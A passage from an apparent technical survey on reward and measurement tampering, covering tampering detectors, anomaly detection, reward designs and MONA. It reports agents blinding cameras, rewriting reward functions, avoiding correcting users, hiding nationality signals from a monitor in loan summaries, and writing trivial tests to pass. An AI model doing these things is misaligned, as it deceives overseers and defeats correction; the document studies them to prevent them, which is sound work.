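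Part of the difference comes from how well the models could predict the measurements. On a similar scale from 0.5 to 1, their predictions of the combined measurement scored 0.93 for diamonds and 0.91 for stories, but only 0.75 for text properties and 0.80 for functions. A model that cannot predict whether a program will pass its tests is unlikely to contain a clear representation of whether the program is correct. Conflicting measurements are also common in the text-property and function datasets. A program with an ordinary bug often passes some tests and fails others, so a conflict is poor evidence of tampering.

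Designers who use such a score also have to choose a threshold. Without labels showing which examples were fake, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of positive diamond examples, one for the fakes and one for the real successes. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The evidence probe let through 3.8%, and the dirtiness probe let through 3.5%.

In a variation on the stories, the researchers added a passage to each one stating whether the auditor would find conflicting results or signs of tampering. Probing for evidence of tampering then failed because of the problem of the two reporters. The probe could learn to detect whether the auditor would find evidence, which is easy to read off the passage, instead of whether there was any tampering, as the designers wanted. Training the whole model from scratch to recognise the evidence worked much better, with some versions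 scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

The largest model in the main experiments had 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading systems of 2026. All the examples were fixed in advance, so no agent was searching for a form of tampering that the detector would miss.

### Looking for an unusual calculation

In the trusted diamond examples, the three measurements agree because the diamond is there, while in a fake positive they agree because of separate tricks. A detector might tell these cases apart by checking whether the model predicts agreement for the usual reason. This is the idea behind *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal calculation without having to know what kind of tampering to expect.

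In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detection on models that answer questions in two ways. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The topics included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. A detector learned only from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to pick out the cases with names from Bob's group among hard questions.

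One of the simpler detectors measures how far the model's internal numbers $z$ are from their average $\mu$ on trusted questions:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the numbers normally vary together. A difference counts for more in directions where the numbers normally vary less.

The best detector for each model scored an average of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, where guessing again gives 0.5. This detector could also use the unlabelled test questions, including the anomalies. Detectors that had only trusted examples did somewhat worse, but their situation is more realistic for catching a new kind of tampering the first time it occurs. On Llama, average scores for topics other than arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to guessing. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that was effective on every model and task.

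The best detector worked even when the faulty rule happened to give the same answer as the honest method, scoring 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. This is encouraging for the diamond problem, where the predicted images are the same whether or not the diamond is there. However, the detector may have been responding partly to the names. An earlier version of the task used only "Alice" and "Bob", and adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every topic but one.

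The approach assumes that an honest success in a new situation will look more familiar inside the model than a fake does. This assumption can fail. If a robot that has always vacuumed starts to mop, a detector may flag the clean floor as suspicious. The detector may also miss a fake that activates the model's usual representation of a clean floor.

Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms if tampering were rare. Suppose 1% of runs involve tampering, and the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is then

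$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.08.$$

That may be good enough for choosing which runs to inspect or leave out of training. Johnston and colleagues also think the technique could be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

### Depending on the detector

Designers could lower an agent's reward whenever a detector reports tampering. A commenter on *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up to the 2023 benchmark, objects that this trains the agent to avoid both tampering and detection. A sufficiently capable agent might keep tampering and learn only to avoid detection.

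However, a detector with access to the agent's internal computations may be harder to fool than one with access only to its behaviour. If the agent represents "the floor is clean" and "the picture looks clean" in clearly different ways, the detector could use that difference even when the pictures are identical. The benchmark does not test this, because nothing in it tries to evade the detector. In the follow-up, the researchers also admit that they have no precise definition of measurement tampering that would show whether a new dataset has the structure their techniques need.

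Another commenter suggests treating detection as an alarm: if an agent directly tampers with its reward system, developers should stop it and find out which of their assumptions was wrong, instead of adjusting the reward and continuing. This avoids training the agent against the detector, but developers would have to be willing to stop the agent.

All these techniques also need measurements that would be good enough if nobody tampered with them. A commenter on *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same research, doubts that designers can build such measurements for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks with concrete results that appear soon. For example, overseers at a power plant could check whether an AI system was generating electricity, buying it elsewhere or hacking the meters. But the researchers accept that some work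 has no such measurements. If people can recognise good research only once the whole problem is solved, even a perfect tampering detector would not catch an AI system that deliberately produced poor research before then.

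## Goals defined over the world instead of the reading

A tampering detector has to catch a robot that may already have a reason to fool its camera. Designers could instead try to remove that reason by having the robot judge plans based on their predicted effect on the floor.

Suppose the robot with four messes and a 20-step shift has a model of the office that predicts which messes will be on the floor at each step, and it subtracts one point per step for each of them. Cleaning still scores −30. Covering the lens scores −80, because the model predicts that all four messes will stay where they are. If the robot spends two steps covering the lens and then cleans, it scores −38, so covering the lens only wastes time.

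A goal about the floor removes the reward for a false picture but does not forbid the robot from touching the camera. The robot might still cover its lens if that helped it clean, for example to keep spray off the glass. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines the related possibility that an assistant fully sharing a person's goals might obstruct information for the person's benefit.

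### Scoring the future with the current reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent predicts the rewards it will receive, including any that come from a program it has rewritten. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem when he designed Gödel machines, hypothetical agents that can change any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent score every predicted future with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. At step $k$, the agent stops maximising the sum on the left and maximises the one on the right:

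$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$$

Only the subscript of $\Theta^R$ changes. If the cleaning robot considers changing its program to return zero for any picture, it scores that future with the unaltered program, which still counts four messes.

These formulas let the reward function read the state $S_t$ directly. If it reads the camera's picture instead, the score for a future step is

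$$R\big(O(S_t; \Theta^O_t);\, \Theta^R_k\big).$$

The rule is now fixed, but the relationship between the floor and the picture, $\Theta^O_t$, can still change. The robot predicts that the picture will be blank once it has covered the lens, and its current program finds no mess in a blank picture, so keeping that program doesn't stop the robot from covering the lens. The table compares three plans, assuming that the robot needs two steps to rewrite the program or to cover the lens.

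| Plan | Rewards the robot will receive | Current program applied to predicted pictures | Current rule applied to the predicted floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the four messes | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Rewrite the program | −8 | −80 | −80 |
| Cover the lens | −8 | −8 | −80 |

An agent of this kind switches to a new reward function as soon as somebody installs one, so its plans can also change halfway through a task. If it takes this into account, it has a reason to protect its current reward function. In the world of rocks and diamonds, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, such an agent avoids the user who would correct the function, leaves its parameters alone and gathers rocks. Designers can instead make the agent plan as if its current function will govern all its later choices. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt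 and colleagues think the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Both designs need the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force at the time. The design in which the agent protects its reward function also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world will change.

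### Scoring the whole record

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed *observation-utility maximisers*, agents with a fixed utility function $U$ over everything they do and observe. If $h$ is a possible complete record of a run, the agent chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_h P(h \mid \text{record so far}, a')\, U(h).$$

The agent calculates each record's value itself, so it gains nothing by falsifying a reward signal, but it may still gain by falsifying the pictures in the record. If $U$ only counts the messes in the pictures, a record full of blank pictures scores well. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski's essay describing the bridge-building machine, notes that an observation-utility agent would also have a reason to play itself the video.

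A function of the whole record can do better by taking the agent's actions into account. Everitt and colleagues call such functions *history-based rewards*. They show that one of them avoids input tampering whenever some deterministic policy (one with no random choices) reliably does the task. The record includes what the agent did after each observation, so the function can give reward only for as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the version of rocks and diamonds with fake pictures, it would give reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and stopped.

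This proves that a suitable function exists, but designers who could write down the right policy could run it directly. They want a function that recognises a clean floor however the robot cleaned it, which means the function has to determine from the record whether the pictures are still reliable.

History-based rewards also do not generally prevent reward function tampering, because the original function cannot penalise the agent once the agent has replaced it. Designers can cover both cases by having the agent score complete histories with its current reward function.

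### Scoring what the agent believes

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (journal version 2012) proposes that the agent first learn a model of the world and then calculate utility from that model. Hibbard compares this to how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. When he watches a film, he sees things that aren't happening, but they change his picture of a make-believe world, not his beliefs about the dogs.

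The agent chooses the model $q$ that best explains its record $h$:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the model would produce that record, and $\rho(q)$ is a prior probability that favours shorter models. Since the record does not settle everything about the world, the agent averages over the possible histories $z$ of the model's hidden variables, such as where the dirt has been:

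$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

If the robot covers its lens while the floor is dirty, a good model still assigns high probability to histories in which the floor is dirty, so the utility stays low.

Hibbard works through two small examples. In one, the world contains a hidden switch that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches the switch's current value. It can see the switch through a sensor, and it can also overwrite what the sensor shows. With an accurate sensor, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is

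$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875.$$

If it keeps overwriting the sensor, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the sensor alone.

Both of Hibbard's examples reward the agent for matching something in the world, so accurate information is directly useful to it. He does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also points out that an agent in a fully predictable world would not need to keep observing once it had a correct model. A cleaning robot in a fully predictable office would gain nothing by covering its lens, but it might not remove a cloth that had fallen over it.

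Everitt and colleagues generalise the proposal to *belief-based rewards*. The agent summarises its record in a belief state $B_t$, which might be a list of probabilities or the internal numbers of a neural network, and its reward is $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$. The agent could therefore also tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. Suppose the robot's belief state is $(0.9, 0.1)$, a 90% chance that the floor is clean and a 10% chance that it is dirty. If the robot later uses a model that lists the same chances in the opposite order, its belief state becomes $(0.1, 0.9)$, and an unchanged reward function will score the floor as probably dirty.

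The remedy resembles the one for reward functions. The agent judges future events with its current model, so it predicts that the floor will stay dirty even if it edits its later beliefs. If it also considers that a different model may guide its later choices, it may have a reason to protect its current model from change, possibly including further training. An agent that doesn't consider this has no reason to influence its later models, provided that its reward function stays fixed and its model is private.

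Belief-based rewards work only if the belief state contains the facts that matter. A model that learns by predicting pictures can leave dirt out of its belief state without predicting worse, unless the dirt could affect a later picture. If somebody might take the cloth off the lens, the model has to keep track of the messes to predict what the camera will show. In the world with fake diamonds, a fifth fake clears the agent's view, so keeping track of the real ones helps its model predict what the agent will see.

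In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent does not perceive its reward directly, but it can estimate the reward at any moment with an experiment, which may use up resources. The cleaning robot might wipe a tile with a white cloth to check whether it is clean. The paper derives a limit on the agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy. The robot's designers would still have to define what the wipe is meant to measure, since the robot could use a cloth that does not pick up dirt.

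### Treating reward as evidence

Designers may not be able to write down a utility function even if they have a good model of the world. Dewey also proposed *value learners*, which assign a probability to each of many possible utility functions and revise those probabilities as they observe more. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* argues that value learners cannot wirehead in the traditional sense, because they update their utility function by an abstract process rather than a physical one. However, an agent's observations are still physical, and it may be able to change them to support a goal that is easier to meet.

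*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows how this could happen and proposes a way to prevent it. The agent starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each utility function $u$. When it receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every function that would have given that state a different value:

$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s) = r]}{\sum_{u'} C(u')\,[u'(s) = r]}$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The agent also has predictions $B(s \mid a)$ of the state that follows an action and $B(r \mid s)$ of the reward it will observe there. It values an action at

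$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r).$$

This gives the same result as maximising reward, even though it looks like a goal about the state. Every function that remains after the update gives the state a value of $r$, so their average is also $r$.

In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. That reward would rule out the first function, so the altered evidence would favour the goal that is easier to meet. The agent therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

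To prevent this, the paper allows the agent only those actions for which

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

in every state that might follow. The left side is the probability of observing the reward, and the right side is the probability that the state really has that value according to the agent's current beliefs about utility. If the chess agent fixes its sensor and loses, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but it gives only a 1/3 chance to losing being worth that much. The two sides differ, so the rule excludes the plan. For the actions that remain, the value becomes

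$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The formula no longer includes the observed reward. Losing is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

The designers need initial probabilities $C(u)$ that agree with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensor works properly, but they do not have to list the ways of tampering. The paper suggests calculating these probabilities from a few states where the designers know the reward is undistorted. In its toy experiment with ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. Under most settings, only actions that left the reward undistorted passed the test.

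The proof covers only one action followed by one reward. The test can also allow tampering that leaves the expected rewards unchanged. In the neutral chess position, for example, the test would allow the agent to fix its sensor at 0, because both utility functions predict a reward of 0 there. The agent would have no reason to do so.

The method deals with distortion of the reward signal between the principal's judgement and the agent. It assumes that the principal sees the true state and assigns the correct inner reward. If a robot hides dirt from the person who scores it, the person assigns the wrong reward, and the robot receives it without the distortion that the method models.

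Everitt and colleagues also discuss learning the intended reward function from other evidence, such as a user's corrections. The agent needs a rule for how likely each correction is under each possible reward function. It never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this rule from data, and the designers have to supply it. If the designers assume that corrections come from a roughly rational user, the rule will not describe corrections that the agent has tampered with.

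Alternatively, the agent can use the reward function it predicts the user would have given it if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the world of rocks and diamonds, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function to reward diamonds, and it uses the corrected function whatever it actually does. This removes the benefit of avoiding the user. But the agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

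### Picking out "mess" in a learned model

A utility function over states of the world can still reward tampering, because the sensor is part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the example

$$u(s) = d_s(u'(s)),$$

where $u'$ produces the inner reward and $d_s$ is the distortion present in state $s$. An agent with this utility function does best by making $d_s$ return the maximum. A value learner that includes the function among its possibilities also cannot rule it out, because it agrees with every reward the agent observes, whether or not the agent has tampered.

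The paper proves that the incentive disappears if utility depends only on parts of the state other than the distortion. The cleaning robot's utility, for example, would depend on the floor but not on the lens or the camera's memory. But the designers would have to find which part of the robot's model represents the floor. If the model is a neural network that the robot learned, it may contain thousands of numbers with no labels to show which ones represent mess.

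Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a text description or a set of images, and having it look for a matching structure in its model. He assumes that the agent has an algorithm for this but does not describe one. If nothing matches, the agent may fail or keep learning in case it finds a match later. The specification may also match several structures. For example, a photograph of a dirty floor resembles the robot's representation of the camera picture at least as closely as its representation of the floor.

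The designers could instead show the robot many situations and label each floor as clean or dirty. Demski considers a machine that learns its model purely by predicting what happens, and then learns a classifier, a program that sorts states of the model into those that meet the goal and those that do not. The hope is that the classifier will reject a cloth on the lens because the floor is still dirty, or a video in front of the camera because no bridge has been built, even if it was never trained on those tricks.

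But if the camera works properly in every example, the labels fit "the floor is clean" and "the picture shows a clean floor" equally well. The same ambiguity produces the two kinds of reporter in the diamond problem. Under Arbital's article on environmental goals, a solution must keep working when the agent gains new abilities, such as putting a screen in front of the camera.

### Ways to specify the goal

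Adding examples of deception to the training data can help the robot distinguish the state of the floor from the camera image of it. The designers could place a photograph of a clean office in front of the lens and label the situation "dirty". A classifier can distinguish this situation from a clean office if its input is a good model of the room, but not if its input is only the camera image. The robot may then learn a general concept that also covers tricks the designers have not thought of.

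Demski points out that another hypothesis also fits all such examples. People have to provide the labels, so "clean" could mean "recorded as clean by people when they trained this system". The designers could contradict this hypothesis only by labeling the same example both clean and dirty, because any label they give a new example becomes part of the record.

The hypothesis about the record fits even better than the intended one if people make mistakes. Suppose they label 1,000 floors and get ten wrong. The hypothesis that the labels report cleanliness with a 1% error rate gives this exact set of labels a probability of

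$$0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10} \approx 5 \times 10^{-25}.$$

If the robot's model includes an accurate account of the labelling, the hypothesis about the record gives the same labels a probability of 1. An agent whose prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description would then favour this hypothesis unless it took about 81 bits more to describe than the other. With perfect labels, the two hypotheses fit equally well and only the prior separates them. A commenter on the essay worries that an AI system might learn to seek whatever would make a person count it as a good example, and then create stimuli that overwhelm the person's judgement.

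Arbital describes a more gradual way to use examples of deception. The designers repeatedly give the agent new actions that make it easier to get reward without doing the task. At first, the agent receives a separate signal when it gets reward this way. Later the designers switch the signal off and check whether the agent still avoids new tricks. The agent must eventually be able to interfere with the separate signal too, or the test would rely on a sensor that no agent can affect. It must also use its new actions to get better at the task, so that the designers do not mistake an agent that has stopped learning for one that has learned the right goal.

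Eliezer Yudkowsky comments in the article that this may teach an agent only to avoid its own tampering. If a colleague hangs a photograph of a clean office in front of the robot's camera, a robot that has learned "do not tamper" may keep collecting reward while the floor gets dirty, without breaking its rule. A robot with a goal about the floor would have a reason to take the photograph down. Yudkowsky still thinks the approach is worth trying, partly because it is much closer to what researchers could test with existing software.

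He is more hopeful about an algorithm that identifies the right cause of the agent's sensory data. As a starting point, the article assumes that a causal model can describe the environment. In the office, part of it might be

$$\text{spill} \to \text{dirt on the floor} \to \text{light at the lens} \to \text{picture} \to \text{reward}.$$

The algorithm would have to identify the dirt during a training phase in which the agent does not interfere with any signals, and then keep the agent's goal tied to the dirt as the agent's abilities grow. Knowing the correct causal model is not enough, because every variable before the reward is one of its causes. If the algorithm chooses a variable too close to the reward, the robot pursues the picture, and if it chooses one too far back in the causal chain, the robot may try to prevent spills by keeping people away from the coffee machine. The designers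 still need a way to specify which cause they mean. Arbital presents this as a research problem and offers no algorithm that solves it.

Demski suggests letting people evaluate the hypotheses directly. They could, for example, classify made-up situations, including some in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. If they call a clean floor in a world without people "clean", their answer counts against the hypothesis about the record, because no person has recorded the floor as clean. The system would also learn to anticipate such feedback when it chooses among hypotheses.

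For this to work, people have to understand the situation the model represents. If the system shows them only a picture of the imagined office, they may miss dirt behind a desk or a photograph in front of the camera, just as they might in a real picture. They need an explanation of everything relevant in the model, including what the picture hides. Demski describes producing such explanations as a large problem of its own. Belief-based rewards raise the same difficulty, because Everitt and colleagues require the reward function to interpret the agent's belief state correctly. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent may be able to get reward by entering them.

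### When the model's concepts change

Even if designers find what represents "mess" in the robot's current model, the robot may later replace that model with a better one. The new model may have a different *ontology*, the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains that a goal defined in the old ontology may have no clear meaning in the new one. The agent then has to settle on a meaning before it can plan towards the goal.

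When a new model merely lists its probabilities in a different order, the designers can restore the goal by swapping them back. The problem is harder when the concepts themselves differ. De Blanc's approach is to look for a mapping $\phi$ from new states to old ones, using what the agent knows about how its actions change the state in each model. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is

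$$U'(x) = U(\phi(x)).$$

Suppose the robot's old model describes each tile as clean or dirty, and its new model also includes a transparent film of grease. In the old model, vacuuming cleans a dirty tile and leaves a clean tile unchanged. Vacuuming also leaves grease unchanged, so the mapping may treat a greasy tile as clean. The robot would then ignore the grease, although its designers might well call it a mess.

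Demski suggests keeping the original labelled examples and relearning the classifier from them whenever the model changes. This avoids translating the old concept, but the examples may not capture a distinction that the new model makes. An early model might have a single variable for "mess in view". When the robot learns that something can cover its lens, that variable may split into "mess on the floor" and "mess in the picture". If the lens was clear in every original example, the labels fit both new variables, and the robot cannot learn from them which one its designers meant.

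## Training methods that reduce the incentive to tamper

Designers who cannot give a robot a goal about the floor itself can still change how training uses the reward they have. Ordinary training can reinforce covering the lens because it credits that action with later rewards, or with feedback that the covered lens has distorted. A method called MONA removes the credit for later rewards, and decoupled approval removes the advantage of distorting the feedback.

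### Camera Dropbox

Camera Dropbox is a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. It derives from *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), in which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a robot that pushes blocks into a hole and receives a small penalty for every step. The programmer wants only one block in the hole. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a page about a later implementation, describes a 5-by-7 grid with six blocks and a camera that monitors the bottom row.

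*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller version, usually a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes. The hole is in the bottom left corner, and the camera looks towards it along the bottom row. The episode ends when the camera sees a box enter the hole. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other box in unseen and then push in the first.

The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 on every other step. If it needs five steps for one box and 20 for two, the totals are

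$$1 - 4 \times 0.01 = 0.96 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - 18 \times 0.01 = 1.82.$$

The step penalty is too small to change this ranking, because a two-box plan that used the maximum 50 steps in an episode would still earn 1.52. The designers' score, which the agent never observes, subtracts a point for the second box, so the 20-step plan gets −0.18.

The camera in this world determines when the agent has to stop. It does not supply the reward, which counts the boxes correctly throughout. Blocking the camera is a case of blinding, and it lets the agent keep collecting reward.

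### Training on one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that chooses

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \Big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for one step and the sum covers the rest of the episode. Pushing a box in front of the camera loses 0.01 at that step, but training reinforces it because of the two points that follow.

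MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It replaces the sum with an overseer's forecast:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training gives an action no credit for anything that happens afterwards. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but must give the approval without seeing how the action turns out.

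In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues simulate an overseer who expects the agent to push in one box and stop. Suppose the agent is five steps from finishing. A step along the honest route leaves four steps, which the overseer values at $1 - 3 \times 0.01 = 0.97$, so the step scores $-0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96$. A step towards blocking the camera might leave the agent six steps from an honest finish. That step would score $-0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94$, so the agent prefers the honest one. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the other step as the start of a trick, as long as they see no use for it.

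Farquhar and colleagues use the causal influence diagrams described earlier to prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive on the action's immediate result and on the reward and approval it gets for it, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has such an incentive on everything up to the end of the episode. The proof uses the earlier rule about directed paths. A MONA agent's action is not meant to maximise later rewards, so no path through a later state leads to anything the action is meant to maximise. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera affects only later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to block it unless the overseer approves.

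The protection therefore depends on what the overseer forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy for the original reward. In Camera Dropbox, that policy blocks the camera. An overseer who accurately predicted the observed reward, without asking whether the plan made sense, would therefore train the agent to tamper.

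### Longer horizons and worse forecasts

A compromise between MONA and ordinary training is to add up rewards over a limited number of steps, called the optimisation horizon. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the resulting policies for horizons from one step to the whole episode. With accurate forecasts, an agent with a horizon of one step did not learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, agents blocked it from more starting positions.

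Armstrong's *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017), an animated version of the original model, shows a similar pattern as the robot's search depth increases. At a depth of 6, the robot finds out how to push one box into the hole, and the camera then turns the robot off. At 17, it blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes, and at 20 it pushes in all of them.

Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the forecasts to imitate a poor overseer. Agents with short horizons then failed at the task more often, and doing it well required a longer horizon. Even with large errors, agents performed well without tampering at some horizon. Agents that got no approval at all also needed a longer horizon, but they tampered less than agents with very noisy approval.

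The longest safe horizon depends on how long the agent needs to tamper with the sensor. In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent tampered. Designers of a real system would not know how quickly an agent could tamper, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon.

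Even a cautious horizon does not guarantee that an agent won't tamper, because the agent may complete the first steps by chance and need only a few more to finish. If a MONA agent in Camera Dropbox found the view already blocked and the second box next to the hole, it would have a reason to push the box in, since that push earns a point immediately. A longer horizon also does not always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

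They also trained neural networks with PPO, the policy gradient algorithm from the earlier button experiments. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera in two of three trials, while PPO with MONA learned to push in one box. In a further test, they started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. Because this agent already knew how to tamper, MONA cannot have worked there just by keeping it from discovering how.

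### When approval depends on outcomes

A loan application task shows how easily an overseer can reintroduce the incentive to tamper. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarises an application and then decides from the summary alone whether to accept it. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. A second copy of the model monitors the summaries and penalises any reference to nationality.

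The researchers generated the applications so that the rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not. The best average score without using nationality is therefore

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

Ordinary training produced models that scored higher than this, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The models had learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, one summary described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, while another expressed much more doubt about an English applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the models' scores fell sharply. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the same change had no effect on their scores.

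Farquhar and colleagues then gave the summary to a frozen model, whose training had stopped, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval, instead of judging the summary by itself. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone again, although training still covered only one step at a time. The frozen model responded to the tone, its decision matched the label, and the summary earned high approval. In the causal diagram, this change adds a path from the summary through the decision to the approval.

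A cleaning robot's overseer could make the same mistake. If the overseer rated the robot's actions by the camera's next few pictures, hanging a cloth over the lens would get a high rating.

Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest overseer asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task without the agent. This is restrictive, so the researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. Overseers could also consult a prediction market, but traders who noticed a hidden signal in a loan summary might bet on a high reward, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the trick. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole episode and passes back the final reward recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

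### What MONA leaves open

MONA discourages tampering that takes several steps, but not tampering that takes only one. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a programming task in which a model writes ten tests and then a program that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not on how much they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program would pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones. However, MONA would not discourage the model from writing a program in the second step that stored the expected answers.

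Much therefore depends on what counts as a step. Covering the lens takes many steps if each step is one movement of the robot's arm, but only one if the robot can choose "cover the lens" from a menu. A software agent may likewise need only one command to replace a scoring file. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer, because under the theorem it still has reason to control the overseer's approval. Letting the agent explain each action before the overseer judges it might improve the forecasts, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it could make single-step reward hacking more likely. Training with MONA also does not remove a tendency to tamper that a model acquired in another way.

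Finally, an overseer may withhold approval from a brilliant step as well as a tampering one, because they see no use for either. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first thought was a blunder. They think such moves would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. An agent trained with MONA can still do better than one trained by imitation. If the approval is an accurate forecast of the reward an expert's policy would go on to earn, MONA provably earns at least as much reward as that expert. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They developed it for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow.

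### Learning to approve

The simulated overseer in Camera Dropbox has perfect knowledge of the intended policy, which real designers would lack. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when the overseer has to learn. He first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Training | Tampered | Did the task as intended | Failed |
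|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| PPO with MONA and exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they do not come from independently repeating the training. The 91.5% figure is also not the chance that ordinary training produces an agent that tampers, since one of the three ordinary trials in the original paper did not produce such an agent.

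Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was part of tampering. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

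An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to tamper, so the absence of tampering is weak evidence of safety. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run each. Heath acknowledges that longer training might have taught the agent the task or brought the tampering back. His classifiers are also proxies learned from limited data, so an agent might learn to exploit them like any other imperfect reward.

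### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

MONA assumes that the overseer's judgement reaches the training program intact. *Decoupled approval* is meant for cases where the agent can distort that judgement on the way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, also start from an overseer who rates single actions with their long-term effects in mind. In their method, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the overseer about the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the feedback, and does not update on $a$.

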